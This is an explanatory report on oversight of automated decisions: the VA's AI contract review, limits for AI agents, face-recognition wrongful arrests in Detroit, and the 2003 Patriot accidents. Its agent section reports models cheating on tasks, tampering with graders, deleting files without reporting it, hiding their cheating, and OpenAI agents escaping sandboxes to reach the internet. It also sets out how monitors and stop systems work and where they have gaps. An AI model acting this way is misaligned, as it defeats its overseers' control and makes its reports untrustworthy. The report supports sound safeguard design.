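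The instructions never defined terms such as "core medical/benefits" or "necessary consultants", and no software setting can fix that. Officials first have to decide which services the VA needs, and the deadline did not leave enough time for that. They can then test the wording by having two procurement officers apply it separately to the same 50 contracts. If the officers disagree about, say, 15 of them, the model has no agreed standard to follow.

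In one case the model wrote "Not found" in every field but still marked the contract as munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". According to ProPublica, the contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The printed instructions for judging whether a contract was munchable gave the model no way to answer that it had too little information.

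*Abstention* provides that answer. In the simplest version, the model passes every contract that lacks a description to staff. A more general version gives each answer a confidence score, for example by running the model several times and measuring how often it gives the same result, and passes every contract that scores below a threshold to staff. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 contracts wrong, with 30 errors among the 600 contracts above the threshold and 170 among the 400 below it. Abstaining on the 400 would cut the error rate of the remaining answers from 20% to 5%, but staff would have to read 400 files. A model can also repeat the same mistake every time and so receive a high score for a wrong answer, so the agency has to check the scores against cases with known answers.

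ProPublica describes no systematic test of this kind. Lavingia and other DOGE staff revised the instructions after looking at earlier results, but all the clarifications they added concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Such revisions tend to make a model flag more contracts for cancellation, but they don't show how many of its flags are wrong.

In a *trial run*, the software judges the same contracts as staff, who do not see its results, and nobody acts on its output. The agency then counts the contracts the software wrongly marked for cancellation and the wasteful ones it missed. Ten officers judging 20 contracts each could produce a test set of 200 in a day or two. If the software's true error rate were 20%, a test of this size would usually give an estimate between 14% and 26%, which is precise enough for the agency to stop a bad launch. The agency does some work twice during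 the trial and saves nothing, but even a 30-day deadline leaves time for it.

*Release in stages* limits the damage from errors that the trial missed. The VA could have started with one type of contract in one region and expanded only if errors stayed below a set limit. It had a similar choice with disability claims. In March 2025 a senior VA official told DOGE in an email that a small pilot, part of a plan to use AI and other automation, had cut processing time to under 30 days for 3% of recent claims, and that the aim was 30% and then more. With over two million claims a year, reaching 30% would raise the number of fast claims from about 60,000 to 600,000. An error rate of 1% would then produce 6,000 wrong decisions a year instead of 600. The passage ProPublica quotes from the email gives the pilot's speed but no error rate. But expanding slowly keeps veterans outside the pilot waiting,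 and the average decision took 130 days.

### How much AI agents differ

Lavingia's script could only recommend cancellations. An AI agent with access to the VA's software could also send the termination notices, and it might reach its goal in a way nobody intended.

The testing company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains. These are six of the 20 models' scores as of early December 2026, including some reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

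| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so an agency has to check the specific model it is buying. A low average also doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well on a particular job. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. That would be a serious problem for an agency whose work resembled that one scenario.

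Telling an agent not to cheat helps only partly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. An agency therefore needs limits built into ordinary software between the agent and the systems it uses, where the agent cannot change them.

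### Limits outside the model

*Least permission* means that an agent can reach only the records and tools its task requires, and only for as long as it needs them. An agent that reviews contracts needs to read them but does not need an account that can cancel them. Software outside the model checks each request against a list and refuses any that are not on it. The agent is less useful when a task unexpectedly requires more access, because it has to stop until an employee grants it.

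*Confirmation* delays an action until a person approves it. Faisal reports that in one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A confirmation request that named the file's users could have prevented the deletion. But asking for approval for every action would make the agent nearly useless. If it takes 500 actions a day and each approval takes two minutes, staff would spend almost 17 hours a day approving them. If only five of those actions are irreversible, approving just those takes ten minutes.

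User reports give some support for requiring confirmation for only a few actions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents. About 79% involved no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and a language model rated the harm, so the figures cannot show how often agents fail.

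*Spending and rate limits* cap how much an agent can do in a given time. An agent with a wrong rule might cancel 2,000 contracts within an hour. With a limit of 20 a day, staff who noticed the mistake after three days would have 60 cancellations to reverse. The same limit would make 2,000 justified cancellations take 100 working days, so an agency should raise it as evidence of the agent's accuracy builds up.

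*Logs* record each document the agent read, each tool it used and each approval it received. The agent must not be able to edit them, and its own account of what it did cannot replace them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Logs take up storage space, and staff need time to read them. In a benefits office, they also create another store of sensitive information about claimants.

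*Rollback* restores the state before a mistake. The system can do this for database records by keeping every earlier version, but it cannot restore a maintenance service once the supplier has dismissed its technicians. An agency might therefore hold each termination notice for five working days before sending it, which would mean paying for five more days on every contract it was right to cancel.

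### OpenAI's offline training and 35-second stop

OpenAI adopted several of these restrictions after its own agents got out of their test environments. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the incident in detail. The agents had access to a shared service that supplied software packages. They used it to reach the internet and wrote files to it to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. This was a failure of least permission, because agents that only need to fetch packages do not need write access.

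OpenAI then reduced standing privileges, removed potentially vulnerable shared services and tightened network restrictions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On 20 September another agent still got online while working on a search exercise. It sent questions to an outside chatbot through a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses. A monitor noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the agent ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). Detection worked fairly well, but OpenAI had no fast way to act on it.

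OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the restrictions that now apply from training to public release. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It surrounds them with a restricted software environment, a virtual machine that separates their work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. OpenAI also has its strongest models attack these barriers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

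The new stop system, Control Room, works at the point where a job asks for more output from the model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
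3. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether it still has permission and refuses if it does not.

The whole process can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. It works even if researchers have not built a stop function into their own programs. But the 35 seconds start only when the order to stop is given, so if a monitor again needed 15 minutes to notice a problem and then stopped the job automatically, the agent would still have over 15 minutes online. Control Room also blocks only the model's output, so a program that an agent had already started could keep running unless something else stopped it.

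These restrictions have slowed OpenAI down. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company paused a form of training for its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Models trained offline also cannot practise on live websites, so engineers have to build substitutes.

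A public agency cannot copy all of this, because an agent that handles claims needs access to live records. Its situation is closer to OpenAI's internal use of its models, which can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. For internal use, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on testing models beforehand and monitoring them while they run. It also generally requires employees who use its coding agent to run a tool that sends risky actions back to them.

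An agency would also have to decide what happens when the stop system fails. If Control Room fails, it blocks all model output, which delays some of OpenAI's research. In a benefits office, the same default could leave people without money. During such a failure, the agency should halt new cancellations but continue existing payments, and staff should rehearse this on the real system before an agent handles its first claim.

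## Face recognition and wrongful arrest in Detroit

Police face recognition, like the VA's contract script, is only advisory. It suggests who the person in a picture might be, and officers decide what to do next. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after a detective treated a suggested match as if it were evidence.

### From a shop video to an arrest warrant

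In 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit while a security camera was recording. The investigation reached Williams in five steps:

1. Police took a still image of the thief from the video. It was dim and grainy.
2. The Michigan State Police searched a database of 49 million photographs for similar faces.
3. The search returned 243 candidates. An examiner chose the ninth, a driver's licence photograph of Williams.
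4. A detective had his photograph shown in a line-up with pictures of other men. A security contractor for the shop picked Williams, after watching the video but never having seen the thief in person.
5. The detective applied for an arrest warrant, and a magistrate granted it.

The database and list figures come from *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026). The software had ranked eight other photographs as more similar to the thief than Williams's photograph.

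The police began to treat the lead as proof at the fourth step, the line-up. A line-up normally tests a witness's memory of a person, which is independent of the images the software analysed. The contractor instead compared a photograph with the video, much as the software had done. The police now had two judgements about the same resemblance, although these seemed to be separate pieces of evidence.

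American police need probable cause to arrest someone, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed the crime. Williams sued, and his lawyers alleged the detective misled the magistrate by leaving information out of the warrant application. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case page from the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him, the city had no policy on face recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in the dangers of misusing it.

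### Scores, thresholds and database size

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. NIST, the US standards institute that tests this software, warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that the score is not a probability. A score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that two pictures show the same person. Each developer uses its own scale, which may run from 0 to 1 or from 300 to 10,000.

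A threshold is the lowest similarity score that counts as a match. Raising it reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones. An airport gate needs a high threshold because nobody checks most of its results. Police often set no threshold in investigations, so the software returns the most similar faces it has, however weak the resemblance, and an examiner chooses among them.

More photographs mean more chances of a false match. With ten million photographs and one false match per million comparisons, a search returns ten false candidates on average. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance of at least one as 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ, where *f* is the false match rate and *N* is the number of people in the database. At one false match per million comparisons, the results are:

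| People in the database | Average false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.99% |

The formula fits most search software, but a significant minority of algorithms adjust their scores so that false matches do not increase with the size of the database. This adjustment doesn't help if the police set no threshold, because the search still returns a list.

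If the offender is not in the database, every candidate the search returns is wrong. A bigger database is more likely to include the offender, but it also makes the closest wrong match look more like the offender.

### Accuracy in tests and on the street

Good face recognition software nearly always finds the right person when that person is in the database. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that in March 2025 software from the company Keyless ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches in one of NIST's tests, yet placed only 11th. The searches compared webcam images with 1.6 million mugshots, and the right person was always among them. The 99.93% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the software would point to an innocent person when the offender was not in the database.

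Patrick Grother of NIST tested ten algorithms by placing a 2004 portrait of himself among photographs of 12 million other people. The software ranked him first even when searching with a picture taken fully from the side, although most or all of the algorithms failed on a few pictures. Grother (2026) says in *Face Recognition* that a search will succeed if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the new image is unaltered and reasonably clear.

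Street cameras often fail the last condition. Poor images can make software match the wrong person as well as miss the right one. In one of Grother's examples, a face only 32 pixels by 24 got a high similarity score against a different person's face. The 99.93% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the software handles a grainy still from a shop.

False matches are also more common for some groups. In Grother's figures for one algorithm at a fixed threshold, two different men aged 20 to 35 would falsely match about once in 24,000 comparisons if both were born in Poland, and about once in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that these gaps persist even with excellent photographs, and can arise when the training data contain too few faces from a group.

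The make-up of the database can widen or hide these gaps. In NIST's test of another algorithm, searches for women who were not in the database produced false matches about 19 times as often for West African women as for East European women, and about 200 times as often for East Asian women. But the database held only 10,675 West African women, compared with 27,994 East European women and 94,115 East Asian women. If women were falsely matched only to others in their own group, the rate per woman in the database would be about 50 times the East European rate for West African women and 60 times for East Asian women. A police database with many mugshots of Black people would therefore expose them to more false matches than the 19-fold figure suggests.

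Detroit's known cases are consistent with this, but there are too few to prove it. The ACLU of Michigan notes that all three people wrongfully arrested in these cases were Black.

### The 2024 settlement

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 without admitting liability. It paid $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The police rules it agreed to follow are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). These are the main terms:

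- Police may not arrest anyone, or ask for a warrant, on the basis of a face recognition lead alone or a lead plus a line-up. They need additional independent and reliable evidence.
- Police may not hold a photo line-up until a supervisor has confirmed that reliable evidence, other than the lead, links the suspect to the crime.
- Only people who saw the offender in person may view a line-up. The officer who runs it must not know which photograph shows the suspect.
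- Police may search only with still images, and only to investigate robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead, and two commanding officers must approve any arrest that follows.
- Officers who request searches must complete training.

The rule limiting face recognition searches to certain crimes would have protected Williams most reliably, because theft from a shop does not qualify. It also requires the least judgement. An officer can persuade a supervisor that weak evidence is reliable, but cannot easily reclassify shoplifting as robbery.

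Prosecutors must also receive a report on any search in a case they charge. The report must include the original image, any edits made to it, anything that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light, and the number of other photographs of the suspect in the database. If the database held four photographs of the suspect and the search returned only one, the failure to find the other three is a reason to doubt the match.

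The settlement also required the department to audit, within 180 days, arrests and warrants that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. If it found no independent evidence in a case, it had to tell the prosecutor. The agreement did not require it to tell the person arrested, who may never have learned that police used the software. Some of these people may have pleaded guilty. Williams's lawyer Phil Mayor told Fortune (2024) that people charged after a scan and a line-up "often face significant pressure to plead guilty".

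Until 28 June 2028, the court can enforce the agreement and Detroit may not weaken the protections it added after Williams sued. Those protections are therefore harder to remove than the American and Canadian rules that the executive can repeal. After that date, the city's Board of Police Commissioners could approve weaker ones.

### Other arrests and other rules

By June 2026, the United States had over a dozen known wrongful arrests linked to face recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). Later lawsuits have drawn attention to more cases. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting, and she spent about six months in jail. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and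 a detective for $10 million. The true total is probably higher, because a case becomes known only if the suspect or a lawyer finds out about the search. Without a national count of searches, nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases.

A rule like Detroit's does not work if officers ignore it. In Florence, Kentucky, police policy already treated a match as only a lead when a detective arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, let Osorio's lawsuit proceed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often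 protects officials from such claims. The prospect of paying damages may deter officers more than a written policy does, but other courts do not have to follow this trial judge's ruling.

Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who identify a suspect through face recognition may not hold a line-up without other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. Detroit's rule is similar, but Indiana's law covers the whole state and does not expire with a settlement.

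The European AI Act's restriction on live face recognition in public places would not have helped Williams, because the police searched with a recorded image. For searches of recorded images, the Act forbids police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the software's output. This rule is one of the high-risk duties now postponed to December 2027. It is also weaker than Detroit's rule, because an officer could argue that a decision made after a line-up no longer rests solely on the software. British police had used face recognition without a statute written for it, and in December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework.

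### The police case

Police value face recognition because cameras often record offenders whom nobody can name. New York's police department reported that 9,850 face recognition requests in 2019 produced 2,510 possible matches, including some in 68 murder cases and 66 rape cases. In cases like these, a search that fails to find the guilty person also does harm, because the offender may attack someone else.

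These figures show that the software often gives detectives a lead, but not how many possible matches were right or how many of the crimes police would have solved anyway. Detroit's department must report its searches and leads to the Board of Police Commissioners every week, and each year it must count the cases in which the technology assisted. It would be more useful to know how many leads ended in a conviction supported by other evidence, and how many pointed to someone police later cleared.

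Traditional methods also put innocent people at risk. In Argueta and colleagues' experiment, people often picked someone innocent even from line-ups that the software had barely influenced. A ban on face recognition would make police rely more on witnesses like these. Police therefore have a strong case for using a match to decide whom to investigate, but that case does not justify arresting the person before investigating.

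### Reviewers and witnesses who see a look-alike

Detroit's requirement for a second examiner may be a weaker safeguard than it appears. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), 801 untrained people reviewed pairs of clear, passport-style photographs, including pairs that commercial software had falsely matched. The reviewers accepted fewer than 10% of the false matches that would pass only a loose threshold, but more than 20% of those that would pass a much stricter one. They also failed to recognise a third of the genuine pairs as the same person.

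A strict threshold is still worth having. If the software makes one false match per 1,000 comparisons, a million comparisons give reviewers 1,000 false matches, of which they might accept about 90. At one per 100,000, they would see ten and accept about two. But the false matches that pass a strict threshold are the most convincing, and a second examiner is likely to be misled by the same resemblance as the first. Trained examiners would probably do better than these volunteers, but police images are usually worse, and police examiners know which faces the software has picked.

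Witnesses face the same problem. Argueta and colleagues had 104 students memorise a man's face by sorting photographs of him, and then view a line-up of six pictures. In some line-ups, the researchers replaced the man with the most similar stranger from a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. These were the results:

| Suspect in the line-up | Picked the suspect | Picked one of the five others | Picked nobody |
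|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Look-alike from 500 photographs | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Look-alike from 5,000 photographs | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Look-alike from 24,000 photographs | 20% | 42% | 38% |

In a fair line-up, an innocent suspect should be no more likely to be chosen than anyone else. That was roughly true for the smallest database, where each of the other five men received about 6% of the choices. With the largest database, the innocent look-alike was chosen more than twice as often as the other men were on average.

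The larger database also makes a witness's choice weaker evidence. When the look-alike came from a database of 500 photographs, students were nearly seven times as likely to pick the right man as the look-alike (55% against 8%), but they were less than three times as likely when it came from a database of 24,000. If police think there is an even chance that their suspect is guilty, a witness's choice should raise that to 87% with the smaller database and only 73% with the larger one. The database in the Williams case was about 2,000 times larger than the largest one tested here, so a witness's choice might be even weaker evidence there.

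The experiment has limits. All the photographs showed Black men, the participants were students at one university, and the largest database was tested in a second round with some different faces. Sorting photographs also differs from seeing a crime. But these details do not change the basic problem, which is that the software selects people for the same resemblance that the witness must then judge.

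Detroit also bars police from putting the photograph the search found into the line-up. This does little to solve the problem, since another picture of the same person will usually look like the offender too. Before Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking, the search returned an old booking photograph of her. Police put her driver's licence photograph in the line-up instead, and the victim still picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description had not mentioned a pregnancy.

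The requirement for independent evidence before a line-up is much stronger, provided the evidence does not depend on appearance. A description such as "a heavily built man in his forties" is weak support, because it may fit thousands of people and the search has already favoured faces like the offender's. Fingerprints, phone records or proof that the suspect was elsewhere can contradict the software's match. Detroit's approval form lists fingerprint, DNA and phone-record results, but it also has a box for "witness statements". If a supervisor accepts a vague description under that heading, the line-up may again become the main evidence for an arrest.

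## The Patriot missile accidents of 2003 and the US rule on autonomous weapons

Patriot is an American air defence system in which a radar tracks approaching objects, a computer classifies them, and launchers fire missiles to intercept them. The soldiers who operate it may have a minute or less to check the computer's classification, whereas Detroit police had months to check the software's match before they arrested Robert Williams. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries mistook two allied aircraft for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

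In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how the US Army came to trust automatic mode after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, had warned against this in a 1992 working paper and later led the laboratory's study of the 2003 accidents.

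### A Tornado that looked like a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado with a crew of two was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A nearby Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles, and its computer classified the plane as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the summary of a Royal Air Force inquiry, explains that the classification rules covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, which made them so broad that a plane coming in to land could satisfy them. The inquiry said the rules should have matched the known threat from Iraq.

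The battery's second check was "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which a ground station sends a radio signal and friendly aircraft reply with a code. The Tornado did not reply to the encrypted signal, most likely because a power supply had failed without triggering a warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely, though a complete power failure in the Tornado's IFF would have prevented that reply too.

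The battery was also cut off from the wider air picture. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked alone, not that software made the decisions. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not been trained to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

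According to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot would therefore not have saved the Tornado. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### An order that fired two missiles

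After the Tornado accident, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before a missile launched. On 2 April, a Patriot nevertheless killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's findings. One battery reported an incoming missile, and the command centre labelled the track as a missile. A second battery, nearer the front, then detected the same object and also mistook it for a missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, much as the line-up in Detroit seemed to confirm the software's match. Central Command did not explain the original error. Hawley attributes it to a false ballistic missile track produced by electromagnetic interference between radars.

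Accounts of the launch differ. The Post reports that the command centre ordered the batteries to fire two missiles. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge only ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on White's plane instead. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reworked copy of a news report, quotes Central Command saying that the centre ordered a battery "to launch status" and that soldiers broke procedure in doing so. That wording is closer to Hawley's account.

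An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against any discipline.

### Machine, design and organisational errors

The accidents combined three kinds of error. The entries for the F/A-18 rely partly on Hawley's account.

| Error | Tornado | F/A-18 |
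|---|---|---|
| Machine: equipment failed or gave a false signal | The plane's IFF stopped working without a warning | Interference created a false missile track |
| Design: equipment worked as built, but the design was unsafe | The rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad | In automatic mode, making a launcher ready also made it fire |
| Organisation: people had the wrong information, training or plans | The battery lacked codes and communications, and planners had routed aircraft without considering its position | Operators treated a shared mistake as confirmation, and the officer did not know or remember that the batteries were in automatic mode |

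The design errors arose because Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley learned of this origin from an engineer. Patriot works much lower, where there may be many friendly aircraft. In Iraq, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon.

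There were about 4,600 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a very accurate classifier would have a high share of false alarms. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones, making nearly a third of all alarms false. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. Welfare fraud scoring has the same problem, since honest claimants can outnumber fraudsters on the list of suspects.

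The inquiries recommended changes to both the aircraft and Patriot. The head of the RAF's Strike Command wanted a ground station to test each plane's IFF after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for safe corridors for returning aircraft, better sharing of data between air defence systems, and more control for Patriot operators. It was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the encrypted IFF, which had already performed badly in many exercises.

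The quickest and most drastic change came after the second accident, when the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came after that. The Army later added checks to the firing decision and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when operators met situations they had not practised.

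### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revision left "the core of the directive" unchanged, according to the Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). A White House memorandum has since ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026). No new version was publicly known by early December 2026, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force.

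The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's current text, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Patriot in automatic mode fits this definition, even though an operator can stop it. These are the main requirements:

- **Human judgement.** The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
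- **Realistic testing.** Tests must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt to it.
- **Time and area.** The weapon must finish an attack within the period and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator.
- **Clear controls.** Trained operators must be able to see which actions the system will take by itself, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
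- **Senior review.** Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use, unless an exemption applies.

The directive does not define "appropriate", and this vagueness has confused even officers. In 2021 a colonel who worked on defences against drones said Pentagon policy required a person to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says this was wrong. Human judgement can mean approving a single target, or deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then chooses its own targets. The flexible wording suits both a missile defence system and a slow-moving ground robot, but it also makes the requirement hard to enforce, because the people running a programme can argue that very little judgement is appropriate for their weapon.

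Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review. The most important exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects such as missiles and not people. Another covers systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, and a third covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, are also exempt. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for any other weapon. Exempt and waived weapons must still meet the requirements for testing and human judgement, but the three officials do not have to confirm that a programme has met them.

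As Lawfare explains, the directive determines which weapons need extra scrutiny but does not prohibit any type. Three officials could approve a weapon that finds and attacks people without supervision, if they were satisfied that it met the directive's requirements and complied with the law of war. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic noted after the 2023 revision that nobody appeared to have ever used the review, although the lack of transparency makes this hard to confirm. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. A ban would have to come from Congress, a treaty or a stricter Pentagon policy.

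### Which requirements would have helped in 2003

Senior review would probably not have prevented either accident. Patriot's automatic mode was a supervised defence against fast missiles, so it would largely have fitted the main exemption from review. The exemption depends on what the weapon is intended to hit, so it does not matter that Patriot hit crewed aircraft in both accidents. The exemption is less certain for the second accident, where Patriot was protecting an advancing division rather than a fixed base.

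The requirement for clear controls would have helped most in the F/A-18 accident, if Hawley's account is right. A display with the warning "ready launchers will fire automatically" would have shown the officer what the order would do. A better design would have required separate actions to prepare a launcher and release it, although this would have delayed the response to a real missile by a second or two.

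For the Tornado, realistic testing looks more useful. A test with hundreds of friendly planes flying their normal routes home, some with broken IFF, would probably have revealed that the Patriot could mistake a descending aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for new tests, and the crowded sky over Iraq was such a change. But tests help only if someone acts on the results. The encrypted IFF had failed in repeated exercises, and Hawley says earlier Patriot tests had produced some similar incidents.

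Basic limits on time and area would have made little difference, since both attacks were brief and took place where Patriot was supposed to operate. A narrower limit, such as blocking automatic fire into the corridors that returning aircraft used, could have helped, although an enemy who discovered the corridors could send missiles through them.

Patriot operators could disengage in 2003, but this did not prevent either accident. The crew in the first accident could have held fire, and the officer in the second could have aborted the missile. The ability to disengage only helps when operators see a reason to use it, and these operators believed a missile was about to hit them.

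The directive addresses the organisational errors least. It governs weapons and their operators, so it would not have repaired the Tornado's IFF or delivered the battery's missing equipment. A simple operating rule could have partly helped by forbidding a battery without current codes and a direct link to headquarters from firing at a suspected anti-radiation missile until someone outside the battery had checked the track. That rule would also have left the battery more exposed to a real anti-radiation missile.

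### The case for speed and the value of a minute

The strongest reason for automatic fire is that people cannot keep up with a massed attack. If ten missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 20 seconds for each, seven will get through before anyone has considered them. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation. People can also die because an operator trusts the system too little.

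Patriot's record in 2003 supports this argument up to a point. None of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Suppose that crews who approved every shot would have stopped six of the nine and avoided both accidents. Automatic mode would then have stopped three more missiles but killed three people, so it would have saved lives overall if those missiles would have killed more than three people in total. That is quite possible, since a single Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in 1991, after a software problem kept a Patriot battery from intercepting it (Ding, 2024). The comparison also favors human approval by assuming it would have prevented both accidents, even though the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire.

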